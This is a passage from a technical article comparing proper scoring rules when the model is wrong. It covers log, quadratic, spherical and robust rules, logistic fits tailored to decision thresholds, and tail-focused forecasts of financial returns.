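Covering everything is a limited guarantee. *TMPO* cites Pinsker's inequality, which limits the error in any probability to √(δ/2) when the log-rule divergence is δ. The learner's lowest possible divergence here is 0.72, so the inequality rules out only errors above 60 percentage points. The learner also covers only what its data contain. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the training data for a model made of several bell curves come from only some of them,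 the model does best under the log rule by giving the others no weight.

### The reversed divergence is not a scoring rule

The machine-learning literature often presents the choice between covering and ignoring peaks as a choice of direction for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The reversed version is

R(p, q) = ∫ q log(q/p).

A temperature that the report leaves out now adds nothing to the reversed divergence, while probability placed where the truth has almost none can increase it greatly. A learner restricted to one bell curve therefore tends to settle on one peak, which is why this divergence is called mode-seeking. In the village, a normal distribution at 0 with a standard deviation of about 1 again minimizes it. The divergence is 0.36 for that curve, compared with 1.20 for a similar curve at 8 and about 2.1 for the log rule's report.

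The spherical rule selects the same curve, but no scoring rule, proper or otherwise, has R as its divergence. Take two reports, q and q₀. For any scoring rule, the entropy cancels when we subtract their divergences:

d(p, q) − d(p, q₀) = L(p, q) − L(p, q₀).

The right-hand side is an average over outcomes drawn from p. If p is an even mixture of two possible truths, this difference must therefore lie exactly halfway between its values for those two truths. Parry and colleagues list this property, that the difference is affine in the truth, among the conditions that characterise the divergences of proper rules. For the reversed divergence, the difference is

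R(p, q) − R(p, q₀) = ∫ q log q − ∫ q₀ log q₀ − ∫ (q − q₀) log p,

which depends on the logarithm of p. A yes-or-no example is enough to show the failure. Compare reports of 80% and 50%. The difference is 0.193 when the truth is 50% and −0.466 when it is 90%, so at 70% it should be −0.137. It is actually −0.061.

Computing R requires the density p itself, whereas a scoring rule needs only the observed outcomes. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) recommends the reversed divergence as convenient when we can evaluate the target density up to a constant but can't easily draw samples from it. With ordinary data, we have samples but not the density. The observed distribution consists of isolated points with no probability between them, so R is not well defined for a smooth report. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding noise to both the data and the model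 before comparing them. On images of handwritten digits, their reversed training produced sharper samples than training on the usual divergence.

### How far apart the peaks must be

The rules' best reports differ much less when the peaks are close together. The table gives each report's mean and standard deviation as the second peak moves towards the first, with the 70% and 30% weights unchanged.

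| Distance between peaks | Log | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.40, 3.80 | 0.00, 1.32 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.20, 2.09 | 0.27, 1.71 | 0.05, 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.60, 1.36 | 0.46, 1.38 | 0.46, 1.39 |

At a distance of 2, the true distribution has only one hump, and all three bell curves fit it about equally well. *Robust and sparse Gaussian graphical modeling under cell-wise contamination* (2018) explains why the spherical rule and its relatives need more separation to fit a single peak. The second peak's influence on a bell curve fitted to the first falls exponentially with the square of the distance between them. For the spherical rule and a curve with a standard deviation of 1, the factor is about 0.37 at a distance of 2, 0.02 at 4 and one ten-millionth at 8. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) reports a similar requirement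 for the reversed divergence, which, with two equal peaks, has a minimum on each only if they are far enough apart relative to their width.

A more flexible learner removes the disagreement at any distance. If the learner in the village could report a mixture of two bell curves, it would report the truth under all three rules. Even the reversed divergence need not lose peaks. Zhang and colleagues used it to train a neural network on data with seven peaks arranged in a circle, and the network recovered all seven. To help the network detect distant peaks, they started with a lot of added noise and gradually reduced it.

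### When the smaller peak is bad data

Now suppose there is no warm wind. Instead, a heating vent blows on the village thermometer on 30% of days and makes it read about 8 degrees too high. The readings are the same as before, but the true temperature has a single peak at 0. The spherical report is now correct, the quadratic report is slightly too wide, and the log report is badly wrong. You can't tell the vent from the wind by the readings alone, so choosing a rule requires knowledge of the thermometer.

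Statisticians who work on contaminated data use two families of proper rules that generalise the quadratic and spherical rules. Kanamori and Fujisawa (2013), in *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models*, write them as follows, with a setting γ above zero:

Density power: γ ∫q^(1+γ) − (1 + γ) q(y)^γ

Pseudo-spherical: −q(y)^γ / (∫q^(1+γ))^(γ/(1+γ))

At γ = 1 these families give the quadratic and spherical rules, and as γ approaches zero their estimates approach those of the log rule. Both remain in use. For example, *Robust estimation via γ-divergence for diffusion processes* (2026) uses the pseudo-spherical family under the name γ-divergence. In fitting, both families weight each reading by q(y)^γ, so readings with very low density under the current report have little influence.

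Kanamori and Fujisawa also explain why the two families differ under heavy contamination. If the bad readings lie far from the good ones, the expected pseudo-spherical loss is almost exactly 0.7 times its value with clean data, so its minimum stays in the same place. Under the density-power rule, the learner is in effect fitting 0.7 times the clean density. Every normal density has an area of 1, so the learner compromises with a lower, wider curve. If the learner may instead report a normal density multiplied by a constant of its choice, the density-power rule recovers a standard deviation of 1 and a constant of 0.7, and so also estimates the share of bad readings. The pseudo-spherical rule can't estimate that share, because multiplying q by a constant doesn't change its loss.

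With less contamination, the quadratic and spherical rules lead to nearly the same report. If the vent affects only 5% of readings, the learner reports a standard deviation of 1.04 under the quadratic rule and 1.00 under the spherical rule. Under the log rule it reports 2.01, twice the correct value.

Dawid and colleagues tested how this affects statistical inference. They drew 95% of their readings from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and 5% from one with a standard deviation of 10. From each sample they computed a region meant to contain the mean and standard deviation of the main distribution 95% of the time. The log rule's regions contained them 65% of the time with 10 readings and only 36% with 30, because more data shrank the regions around the wrong values. The quadratic rule's regions, after a correction for its different sampling behaviour, contained them 89%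 of the time with 10 readings and 94% with 30.

Neither family is robust to every kind of bad data. *Unbiased Estimation Equation under f-Separable Bregman Distortion Measures* (2020) notes that a few values very close to zero, such as 0.0001, can badly distort the fit of an exponential distribution under the pseudo-spherical rule. A related problem occurs with the normal distribution, where a narrow enough spike on a single reading can make the average spherical loss arbitrarily low. With 1,000 readings from the village, the spike would have a lower loss than the best wider curve only if its standard deviation were below about 0.000004, so a sensible lower limit on s prevents the problem.

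### Choosing between wrong models

The same issue arises when a statistician compares several models and expects all of them to be wrong. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018) object in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* that standard Bayesian updating, which uses the log rule, makes the tails of a model matter too much. A modeller may have to add heavy tails just to protect the fit, even if they don't reflect her beliefs. Jewson and colleagues would let her keep the model she believes in and choose the divergence separately, based on what she wants from the predictions.

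Choi, Spencer and Dey extend this idea from fitting one model to choosing among several in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026). They fit each model with a density-power rule and use the same rule to score its predictions for observations left out of the fit. They prove that, under certain conditions, the procedure eventually selects the model whose best approximation is nearest the truth under that rule. If the statistician fits with one rule and scores with another, the procedure can select a model that is nearest under neither.

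The simulation draws 80% of its data from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 20% from one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 10. One candidate model is a normal distribution with thin tails and an adjustable centre, and the other has adjustable, heavier tails but a centre fixed three units away from the correct one. As the sample grew, the log rule increasingly selected the off-centre model, while settings of γ as low as 0.05 and 0.1 increasingly selected the normal one.

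Choi and colleagues found similar reversals in two applications. In one, with 85 measurements of bacterial growth at different temperatures, a curve made of two straight lines scored better than a smooth curve under the log rule, by 16.1 with a standard error of 7.7. The smooth curve scored better at every positive γ they tried. Three measurements accounted for 21% of the total absolute difference between these models under the log rule, but only 5.3% under the quadratic rule.

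The other application concerns 625 wear marks on shoe soles, in a synthetic version of a forensic database. Some of the models assume that marks appear only where the sole touches the ground. One mark lies elsewhere, and that mark alone caused those models to rank below the rest under the log rule, but they ranked above the rest under every positive γ.

The shoe example also shows the risk of this approach. Limiting the stray mark's influence makes sense if the mark is a recording error. But if it is genuine, those models gave almost zero probability to something that happened, and a large penalty is appropriate. Choi and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of settings, including the log rule, and treating a change in the ranking as a sign that the conclusion depends on the choice of divergence.

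### The cost when the model is right

If the data really do come from one normal distribution, the rules differ only in how much data they need, which statisticians measure by efficiency. An estimate with 50% efficiency needs twice as many readings as the log rule for the same precision. Applying the variance formula of Dawid and colleagues to large samples of normal data gives:

| Rule | Efficiency for the mean | Efficiency for the standard deviation |
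|---|---|---|
| Log | 100% | 100% |
| Quadratic | 65% | 54% |
| Spherical | 65% | 43% |
| Pseudo-spherical, γ = 0.2 | 96% | 92% |

The spherical rule therefore needs about 2.3 times as many readings as the log rule to estimate the standard deviation equally well. Smaller settings need far fewer extra readings. *Decomposable Pseudodistances and Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2011) recommends settings between 0.1 and 0.25 for the pseudo-spherical family, based on simulations that included 5% and 10% contamination. *Robust Estimation under Linear Mixed Models* (2020) finds that the density-power family loses little efficiency at small settings and more at larger ones.

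A small γ also gives less protection. With 5% of the village's readings at the false peak, the pseudo-spherical rule with γ = 0.2 yields a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 1.01, which is nearly perfect. With 30% at the false peak, it yields a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 3.95, almost the same as the log rule's report. Under the narrow fit, a reading 8 standard deviations from the centre has only about 0.2% of the weight of a central one. But with 30% of the readings that far out, the narrow fit is no longer stable, because widening the curve gives the false readings more weight, which widens it further.

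## Logistic models of the wrong shape

Most probability forecasts depend on an input, such as a barometer reading or a borrower's income. Logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up the inputs with adjustable weights and converts the sum s to a probability using the logistic function F(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The sum is the model's log-odds of "yes", so the model is correct only if the true log-odds follow a straight line in each input. If they follow a curve, the learner can still fit only a straight line, and the scoring rule determines which one.

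### Four curves and six rules

Elliott and colleagues simulated a million observations from each of four known curves and fitted the same model, F(θx), to each set. The model has no intercept, so its prediction at x = 0 is always 50%, and the learner can adjust only the slope θ. They used the log, Brier and spherical rules and three others. One is the boosting rule, whose threshold weight, (t(1 − t))^(−3/2), grows faster than the log rule's as t approaches 0 or 1. The other two have asymmetric weights, 1/t, which is largest at low thresholds, and 1/(1 − t), which is largest at high ones. The table gives the best slope under each rule when x is spread evenly over its range.

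| True log-odds | Range of x | Log | Brier | Spherical | Boosting | 1/t | 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| −0.5x + 0.2x² | −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.43 | −0.33 | −0.64 |
| −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −1 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| √x | 0 to 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

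In the last row, the true log-odds rise quickly at first and then level off, which a straight line can't do. The slopes imply the following probabilities:

| | "Yes" at x = 2 | "Yes" at x = 10 | "No" at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80.4% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| Log | 70.3% | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 75.8% | 99.7% | 0.33% |
| Spherical | 78.6% | 99.8% | 0.15% |

Each learner reports too low a probability of "yes" at small x and too high a probability at large x. The error changes direction where the learner's line θx crosses the true curve √x, at x = 5.4 under the log rule, 3.1 under the Brier rule and 2.4 under the spherical rule. The log learner makes larger errors than the other two at x = 2 in exchange for smaller ones at x = 10. It still understates the chance of a "no" at x = 10 by a factor of three, compared with 27 for the spherical learner.

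The threshold weights explain the difference. The expected loss changes with the report q at the rate (q − p) w(q), and the report changes with the slope θ at the rate q(1 − q)x. An error at input x therefore pulls on the slope with a strength of

(q − p) w(q) q(1 − q) x.

The log rule's weight, 1/(q(1 − q)), cancels the factor q(1 − q), so an error of a given size at a given x has the same pull whatever the report. Under the Brier rule, the factor remains, so an error at a report of 98% has about a thirteenth of the pull of an equal error at 50%. Under the spherical rule, it has about a thirty-fourth.

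If the log learner used the spherical learner's slope, its log-rule divergence would fall by 0.026 at x = 2 but rise by 0.077 at x = 10. Its Brier divergence would fall by 0.020 at x = 2 and rise by only 0.0016 at x = 10.

The log rule can also make a logistic model less cautious. In the third row of the table, the true log-odds bend upwards, and the log learner's line is steeper than the Brier and spherical learners' lines. At x = 3 the true probability is 98%, and the learners report 86% under the log rule, 82% under the Brier rule and 79% under the spherical rule. In both cases the log learner comes closest to the truth where the probability is extreme, which requires a flatter line when the true log-odds level off and a steeper one when they bend upwards.

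### When the rules agree

All six slopes in the first row are nearly equal. Elliott and colleagues explain this by three symmetries: x and −x are equally common, the true probability at −x is one minus the true probability at x, and the model's probabilities follow the same relation. Their theorem covers the log rule, the rule with weight 1/t, and all mixtures of the two. It also requires the model's overestimates and underestimates to balance on each side of zero, which the log rule's best slope ensures when the three symmetries hold.

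Symmetry has this effect because any weight is the sum of a part that is the same at t and 1 − t and a part that changes only in sign between them. Every error at x has a mirror image at −x, so the second part cancels and only the first affects the slope. For both 1/t and 1/(1 − t), the first part is 1/(2t(1 − t)), half the log rule's weight, so all three rules give the same slope.

This argument does not cover the Brier and spherical rules, whose symmetric weights have different shapes. In the first case, these rules agree with the log rule only approximately, although Elliott and colleagues treat them as agreeing there too. Numerical integration gives best slopes of about 0.220 for the log rule, 0.214 for the Brier rule and 0.207 for the spherical rule. The slopes are close because the model's reports all lie between about 37% and 63%, where q(1 − q) hardly varies and the rules give errors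 nearly the same relative pull.

In the second row, x and the model are still symmetric but the true curve is not. The x² term raises the true probability at both ends of the range. A steeper downward line would fit the left end better, and a flatter one would fit the right end better. These effects largely cancel under the symmetric rules, so those rules give almost identical slopes. The weight 1/(1 − t) puts more weight on the left end, where probabilities are high, and 1/t puts more on the right end, so the slopes under these two weights differ by a factor of two.

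Elliott and colleagues consider such symmetry unlikely in practice. But their model exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it lacks the intercept that an ordinary logistic regression has. In the fourth case, the line 0.9 + 0.25x stays within 0.25 of the true log-odds from x = 0.7 to x = 10, so a learner with an intercept would have much less error to distribute.

### Whose decisions change

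Elliott and colleagues measured how often changing the scoring rule moves a report across a user's decision threshold, for thresholds of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. In the fourth case, replacing the log rule with another symmetric rule changes up to 17.5% of decisions. The slopes show that this maximum occurs with the spherical rule at the 90% threshold, which the spherical learner's reports cross at x = 3.4 and the log learner's at x = 5.1. Replacing the log rule with the Brier rule changes about 12.5% of decisions at that threshold.

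The next table compares each learner with the truth in the fourth case. It shows how often a user with a given threshold makes the wrong decision.

| Threshold | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| 90% | 3% | 10% | 14% |
| 95% | 18% | 35% | 41% |

Users with thresholds of 60% or 80% do best with the spherical learner, and those with thresholds of 90% or 95% do best with the log learner. Users with thresholds below 50% always act and are always right to do so, whichever scoring rule the learner used.

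The threshold alone does not determine which of these rules is better for a user. In the third case, a user with an 80% threshold errs less than 1% of the time with the log learner and 15% of the time with the spherical learner, the reverse of the ranking in the table. Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, similarly conjecture that, for a user with a 50% threshold, every convex proper rule does worse than another on some problem. They give an example in which the ranking of two rules reverses between two data sets, but its error rates appear to be miscalculated. With the slopes they report, the same rule makes fewer errors on both sets, 19.8% against 20.8% and 41.7% against 42.3%.

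In the storm example, the fisherman stays ashore when the public forecast puts the chance of a storm above 25%, and the restaurant owner calls in fewer staff when it is above 75%. Let x in the second case be a barometer reading on a very stormy coast. The chance of a storm is 92% at the lowest reading, falls to 42%, and rises again to 50% at the highest. The fisherman should therefore always stay ashore, and the owner should cut her staff at the lowest 22% of readings.

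| Threshold weight of the rule | Fisherman wrong | Restaurant owner wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0% | 22% |
| Log | Under 1% | 22% |
| 1/(1 − t) | 16% | 6% |

With the weight 1/t, the report never exceeds 70%, so the owner keeps a full staff before every storm. With the weight 1/(1 − t), the report falls below 25% at high readings, so the fisherman goes to sea when the chance of a storm is 43% or more. The log rule weights the two people equally, yet on this coast it works almost perfectly for the fisherman and as badly for the owner as the rule that gives her the least weight.

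Economists often recommend publishing probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions because each user can then apply their own threshold. Elliott and colleagues accept this argument but warn against treating a probability forecast as neutral between users, because whoever fits the model must first choose a loss. They suggest that a forecaster might weight groups of users by size or by the income at stake, but do not settle which weighting is right.

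With little data, choosing the rule that matches the users' needs may bring no benefit. Elliott and colleagues repeatedly fitted the model to 120 observations and graded its next forecasts, comparing learners fitted with the grading rule to learners fitted with the log rule. In the third case, fitting with the grading rule gave a better average score in 75% of 10,000 repetitions for the Brier rule and 82% for the spherical rule. In the fourth case, it did so in only 47% and 52%, even though the best slopes differ widely there. The middle 80% of the spherical learner's slopes spanned 1.58, compared with 0.23 for the log learner, and this extra noise offset the advantage of targeting the right slope.

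These percentages reflect the number of wins, not their size. In the first case, matching won 75% of the time for the spherical rule even though the slopes were almost the same, and Elliott and colleagues suspect the gains were marginal.

### Fitting the model for a single threshold

A forecaster who serves one user with a known threshold does not need to compromise. Suppose a bank loses nine times as much from a default as from turning away a good customer. It should refuse a loan whenever the chance of default exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Banks commonly fit one model to all their data and apply the threshold afterwards. Vinciotti and Hand (2003), in *Scorecard construction with unbalanced class sizes*, object that a model that fits best on average over all customers may fit poorly for those near the threshold, where the decision is in doubt.

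Hand and Vinciotti constructed an artificial example of this problem, which Buja and colleagues recreated with 4,000 points spread evenly over a square. The probability of "yes" at a point depends only on the angle between the bottom edge and a line from the bottom left corner to that point. It rises in proportion to the angle, from 0% along the bottom edge to 50% on the diagonal and 100% along the left edge, so a plot of it looks like a spiral staircase winding around the corner. All the points with a probability of 30% lie on one straight line, at 27° to the bottom edge.

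A logistic regression with two inputs also has straight lines of equal probability, but they are parallel, whereas the true ones fan out from the corner. The model can match any one of the true lines, but not two at once. Under the log rule, the symmetry between "yes" and "no" makes all the model's lines parallel to the diagonal. In a unit square with x₁ measured across and x₂ measured up, the best log-rule fit has its 30% line at about x₂ = x₁ − 0.27, while the true 30% line is x₂ = 0.51x₁. A user with a 30% threshold would make the wrong decision for about 9% of the points.

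Buja and colleagues solve this by tailoring the rule to the threshold, which means choosing a weight that is concentrated there. They use the family

w(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1).

Setting both α and β to 0 gives the log rule, and setting both to 1 gives the Brier rule. When both are positive, the weight averages α/(α + β) and becomes narrower as α + β grows. To center the weight on a threshold of 30%, the ratio of α to β must be 3 to 7. In the paper's text α is 29, which makes β about 68, but in the plot's caption they are 6 and 14. Both pairs give an average of 30%, but the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points with the first and 10 with the second. In the plot, the tailored learner's 30% line lies close to the true one.

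An error's influence on the fitted line is now proportional to q^α (1 − q)^β. With α = 6 and β = 14, an error at a report of 60% has a fortieth of the influence of an equal error at 30%, and an error at a report of 10% has about a twentieth. Points far from the 30% threshold therefore barely affect the line. The lines along which the learner reports other probabilities are still parallel to its 30% line, so its reports are unreliable for anyone with a different threshold.

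Hand and Vinciotti had reached much the same result by a different method. They fitted a model, gave more weight to the cases with reports near the threshold, refitted it, and repeated the last two steps, because the learner can't know at the outset which cases lie near the threshold. Buja and colleagues show that this procedure minimises a proper rule with a bell-shaped threshold weight.

Putting all the weight at the threshold would make the expected loss equal to the user's expected cost. But the loss would then jump whenever a case's predicted probability crossed the threshold and stay constant otherwise, which would make it very hard to minimise. A narrow peak around the threshold approximates this weighting while keeping the loss smooth. If the peak is too narrow, few cases affect the fit and the result becomes noisy, so Buja and colleagues suggest choosing the width by testing several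 widths on held-out data.

If each user had a model fitted for their own threshold, then with unlimited data none of them would do worse than with a single shared model. But separately fitted models can contradict each other. If the line where one model predicts 30% crosses the line where another predicts 50%, some cases will get a probability below 30% from the first model and above 50% from the second.

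### Tests on loans and diabetes

Vinciotti and Hand tried their threshold-focused version of logistic regression on three sets of British financial data. The first covered 21,618 personal loans, of which 11% went bad. The second covered 782 credit card customers, and the third 6,892 customers from whom a bank was trying to recover a defaulted loan. In the last two, about 10% of the cases belonged to the smaller class. They compared the total cost of the focused model's errors with that of ordinary logistic regression's errors at each of a range of thresholds. The focused model's total was usually lower.

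Buja and colleagues tested tailoring on the medical records of 724 Pima Indians, some of whom had diabetes, after removing 44 incomplete records. They first used only the two most informative measurements, plasma glucose and body mass, and fitted separate boundaries for the 10%, 50% and 90% thresholds. The 10% boundary was clearly not parallel to the other two, so the pattern in the staircase example also occurs in real data.

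For the main test, they used all the measurements and split the patients at random 400 times, with 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. They fitted ordinary logistic regression on 200 of the splits and a version tailored to high probabilities on the other 200. Then they computed the average loss on the test patients at four thresholds. At a threshold of 95%, a false alarm has a loss of 0.95 and a missed case has a loss of 0.05. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffled the 400 results between the two methods 100 times and compared the real difference with the shuffled ones.

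| Threshold | Tailored rule compared with the log rule |
|---|---|
| 50% | Slightly worse |
| 80% | No clear difference reported |
| 90% | Better, but borderline |
| 95% | Better, beyond what shuffling produced |

The paper gives three different settings for the tailored rule: α = 4.5 and β = 0.5 in the text, 3 and 1/3 on the plot axes, and 9 and 1 in the caption. All three put the weight's average at 90%, but with β at 1 or below, the weight keeps rising to 100% instead of peaking at 90%. It is 1.5 to 1.8 times as heavy at a threshold of 95% as at 90%. This may be why the clearest gain came at 95% rather than at 90%, the threshold for which Buja and colleagues designed the rule.

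The evidence is modest. All 400 splits reuse the same 724 patients, so they show that tailoring helped on this data set but not that it would help on another. The test also omits the simplest baseline for a 95% threshold, which is never to predict diabetes. At that threshold, one false alarm counts as much as 19 missed cases, so a method could score better merely by predicting diabetes less often.

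### The loss of convexity

Tailoring makes the best fit harder to find, because the loss is no longer convex, as the log loss is with the logistic function. Buja and colleagues prove that a loss in their family is convex only if α and β both lie between −1 and 0, but a weight that peaks between 0 and 1 requires both to be above 1.

Reid and Williamson extend this result to all smooth, strictly positive weights. The loss is convex with the logistic function exactly when the relative slope of the weight, w′(t)/w(t), satisfies

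1/(1 − t) − 2/t ≤ w′(t)/w(t) ≤ 2/(1 − t) − 1/t

at every threshold. It follows that the weight at a threshold t above 50% must be at least 1/(8t²(1 − t)) times the weight at 50%. This minimum is 1.5 at a threshold of 90% and 12.8 at 99%, and it grows without limit. The log rule meets it, with relative weights of 2.8 and 25. The same requirement applies in mirror image below 50%, so no weight that fades towards 0 and 1 can give a convex loss.

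A forecaster could restore convexity by replacing the logistic function. Every strictly proper rule has a matching function, called the canonical link, that makes the loss convex. Under this link, the raw output changes with the probability t at the rate w(t). But if the weight w(t) shrinks as t approaches either 0 or 1, the raw outputs that correspond to probabilities fill only a limited interval. A weighted sum of inputs can easily fall outside that interval, and then no probability corresponds to it.

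Buja and colleagues reply that losing convexity matters less than it seems to. They think a fit's stability depends on how sharply the expected loss curves around its minimum, which depends on the direction of the model's errors. The curvature increases if the true probability is on the same side of the threshold as the report but further from it. For example, under the rule with α = 6 and β = 14, a case with a report of 20% contributes 2.25 times as much curvature if the true probability is 10% as it would if the report were correct. If the true probability is 40%, the case contributes negative curvature and makes the fit less stable.

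Tailoring is therefore fairly safe when the model's reports are too timid around the threshold, and risky when they are too bold, as happens when a model overfits. Buja and colleagues suggest deliberately making the reports more timid by shrinking all the coefficients except the intercept. Their argument covers only how much the estimate varies around the best fit, so a learner that starts training in the wrong place could still end up at another local minimum further away.

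### Why flexible models should gain less

Buja and colleagues expect tailoring to help flexible models less, and boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, illustrates why. Boosting predicts well in practice, even though its rule relies even more heavily on extreme probabilities than the log rule does, which should make it a poor choice for a misspecified model. They conclude that boosting probably does well in spite of its rule, because the sum of trees can follow almost any curve. They found the boosting rule no better than the log rule for fitting linear models.

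In the simulations of Elliott and colleagues, one extra term removes the disagreement. In the fourth case, for example, a learner that could use √x as its input would find a slope of 1 under all six rules, and every user would get the right probabilities. But forecasters rarely know which term is missing, and a model flexible enough to discover it needs more data. Vinciotti and Hand also note that lenders value simple scorecards, in which each fact about a customer adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. As long as lenders insist on that form, the choice of rule will affect which customers they misjudge.

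## Financial and tabular forecasts from models known to be wrong

A forecaster who knows which scoring rule will be used to grade her forecasts can fit her model by minimising that same rule. With unlimited data, this does at least as well as minimising any other rule, because it finds her model's best approximation under that rule. With limited data it can do worse, as sometimes happened in the logistic simulations of Elliott and colleagues. Researchers have tested the strategy on stock returns and tabular data, where the outcome is a number and the models are at best approximately right.

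### A squared error at every threshold

A common rule for numerical outcomes is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For any temperature x, a temperature forecast implies a probability F(x) that the outcome y will be at or below x. The CRPS squares the error of that probability once y is known, and adds up the squares over all x:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The divergence is ∫(F(x) − P(x))² dx, where P(x) is the true probability. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, its CRPS is simply the distance from that number to the outcome.

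The CRPS therefore depends on how far away misplaced probability lies, unlike the log, quadratic and spherical rules. In the mountain village, where the noon temperature is near 0°C on 70% of days and near 8°C on the rest, the best single bell curve under the CRPS has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 4.0, close to the 2.4 and 3.8 that are best under the log rule. A narrow curve at 0 would put F(x) near 100% between the peaks, where the true value is 70%. That error spans about eight degrees and produces a divergence of 0.62, compared with 0.19 for the wide curve.

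A single surprising outcome matters much less under the CRPS than under the log rule. If the forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an outcome three units from the mean gives a CRPS of 2.4 and a log loss of 5.4. At six units, the CRPS is 5.4 and the log loss is 18.9.

### Scoring one part of the range

Some users care about only part of the range of outcomes, such as a risk manager who worries about large financial losses. Counting the log loss only when the outcome falls in that region isn't proper, because a forecaster can lower his expected loss by moving all his probability into the region. Rescaling each forecast so that its probabilities within the region add up to one removes this incentive, but the score then ignores the total probability the forecaster gave the region.

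To keep that probability, *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called censoring, which merges everything outside the region into a single outcome and then applies an ordinary scoring rule. In the paper's example, a vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim believes the numbers are one, four and one, while Pam believes they are two, one and three. Under the log rule, Pam's divergence from the truth is 0.12 and Jim's is 0.32, mainly because she is right about the blue balls. If the only outcomes are "silver" and "not silver", Jim's divergence is 0 and Pam's is 0.07. Rescaling could not distinguish between them, since both would then give silver a probability of 100%.

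De Punder and colleagues prove that censoring turns a strictly proper rule into a strictly locally proper one. Two forecasts that agree within the region get the same score, and any forecast that is wrong there has a higher expected loss than the truth. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) uses "local" differently, to mean that a rule depends only on the probability given to what happened, as the log rule does.

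Under the censored log rule, the loss is −log q(y) if the outcome lies in the region, and otherwise minus the log of the total probability outside it. The CRPS depends on distances, so censoring it requires a position for the merged outcome, usually the edge of the region. For a single tail, this gives the same result as the older threshold-weighted CRPS, which integrates only over thresholds in the tail. For a range in the middle, the threshold-weighted CRPS also depends on how the forecast divides the probability outside the range between the two sides, so it isn't strictly locally proper.

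In tests on financial returns, US inflation and Dutch temperatures, de Punder and colleagues started with six forecasting methods and eliminated those that scored significantly worse. Rescaled rules left 1.8 times as many methods as censored ones on average. Adding a separate score for the probability of the region to the rescaled rules lowered the ratio to 1.3 or 1.2, depending on the score. Censoring seems better at telling forecasting methods apart. But nobody knows the true distributions, so a shorter list doesn't prove that the right methods remained.

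*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) applies the same approach to survival times, where researchers may know only that a patient was still alive when the study ended. The score can then identify the true distribution only up to that point.

### Fitting a normal model to fat-tailed returns

The most direct test of fitting with the judging rule comes from Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*. They simulated daily stock returns y whose variance σ² changes from day to day, and forecast them with a model that they knew to be wrong:

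Truth: σ²(t) = 1 + 0.2 y(t−1)² + 0.7 σ²(t−1), with Student t shocks around a mean of zero

Model: σ²(t) = θ₂ + θ₃ (y(t−1) − θ₁)², with normal shocks around a mean of θ₁

In the true process, volatility fades gradually after a large movement, but the model uses only the previous day's return. The model's tails are also too thin. The Student t distribution looks like a bell curve with fat tails, and lowering a setting called its degrees of freedom makes them fatter.

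Martin and colleagues fitted the model with six rules: the log rule, the CRPS, and four censored log rules for the lowest and highest 10% and 20% of returns. They first fitted it to 1,000 returns, then forecast the next return, added the actual return to the data and refitted, repeating this until they had 5,000 forecasts. The table gives average losses under four of the rules when the shocks have 3 degrees of freedom.

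| Rule used for fitting | Log loss | CRPS | Loss for lowest 10% | Loss for highest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | **2.335** | 1.248 | 0.568 | 0.574 |
| CRPS | 2.452 | **1.233** | 0.625 | 0.654 |
| Lowest 10% | 2.752 | 2.120 | **0.520** | 0.960 |
| Highest 10% | 2.736 | 2.093 | 0.957 | **0.513** |

Each fit does best under its own rule, including the fits for the two rules left out of the table. The advantage shrinks as the model becomes less wrong. For the lowest 10% of returns, fitting with the matching rule instead of the log rule lowers the loss by 0.048 with 3 degrees of freedom, 0.003 with 10 and 0.001 with 30. When Martin and colleagues simulated returns from the model itself, the choice of fitting rule changed each average loss by at most 0.008.

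We can see how the tail rule works in a simpler case, where volatility is constant and returns follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The learner reports a single normal distribution. The last column is for a learner that can't change its mean.

| | Truth | Log rule | Lowest 10% | Lowest 10%, mean fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.36 | 1.85 |
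| Chance of a return below −5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a return above 5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 25% | 0.4% |

The tail of a wide normal curve thins out more slowly, so it better fits the fat tail of the true distribution. Under the tail rule, the learner therefore reports a curve about twice as wide as the true distribution and shifts it to the right so that only about 10% of it lies in the tail. It estimates the risk of a large loss much better than the log learner does, but an investor who used the same forecast to judge the chance of a large gain would overestimate it by a factor of more than 30.

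### A model that cannot respond to the rule

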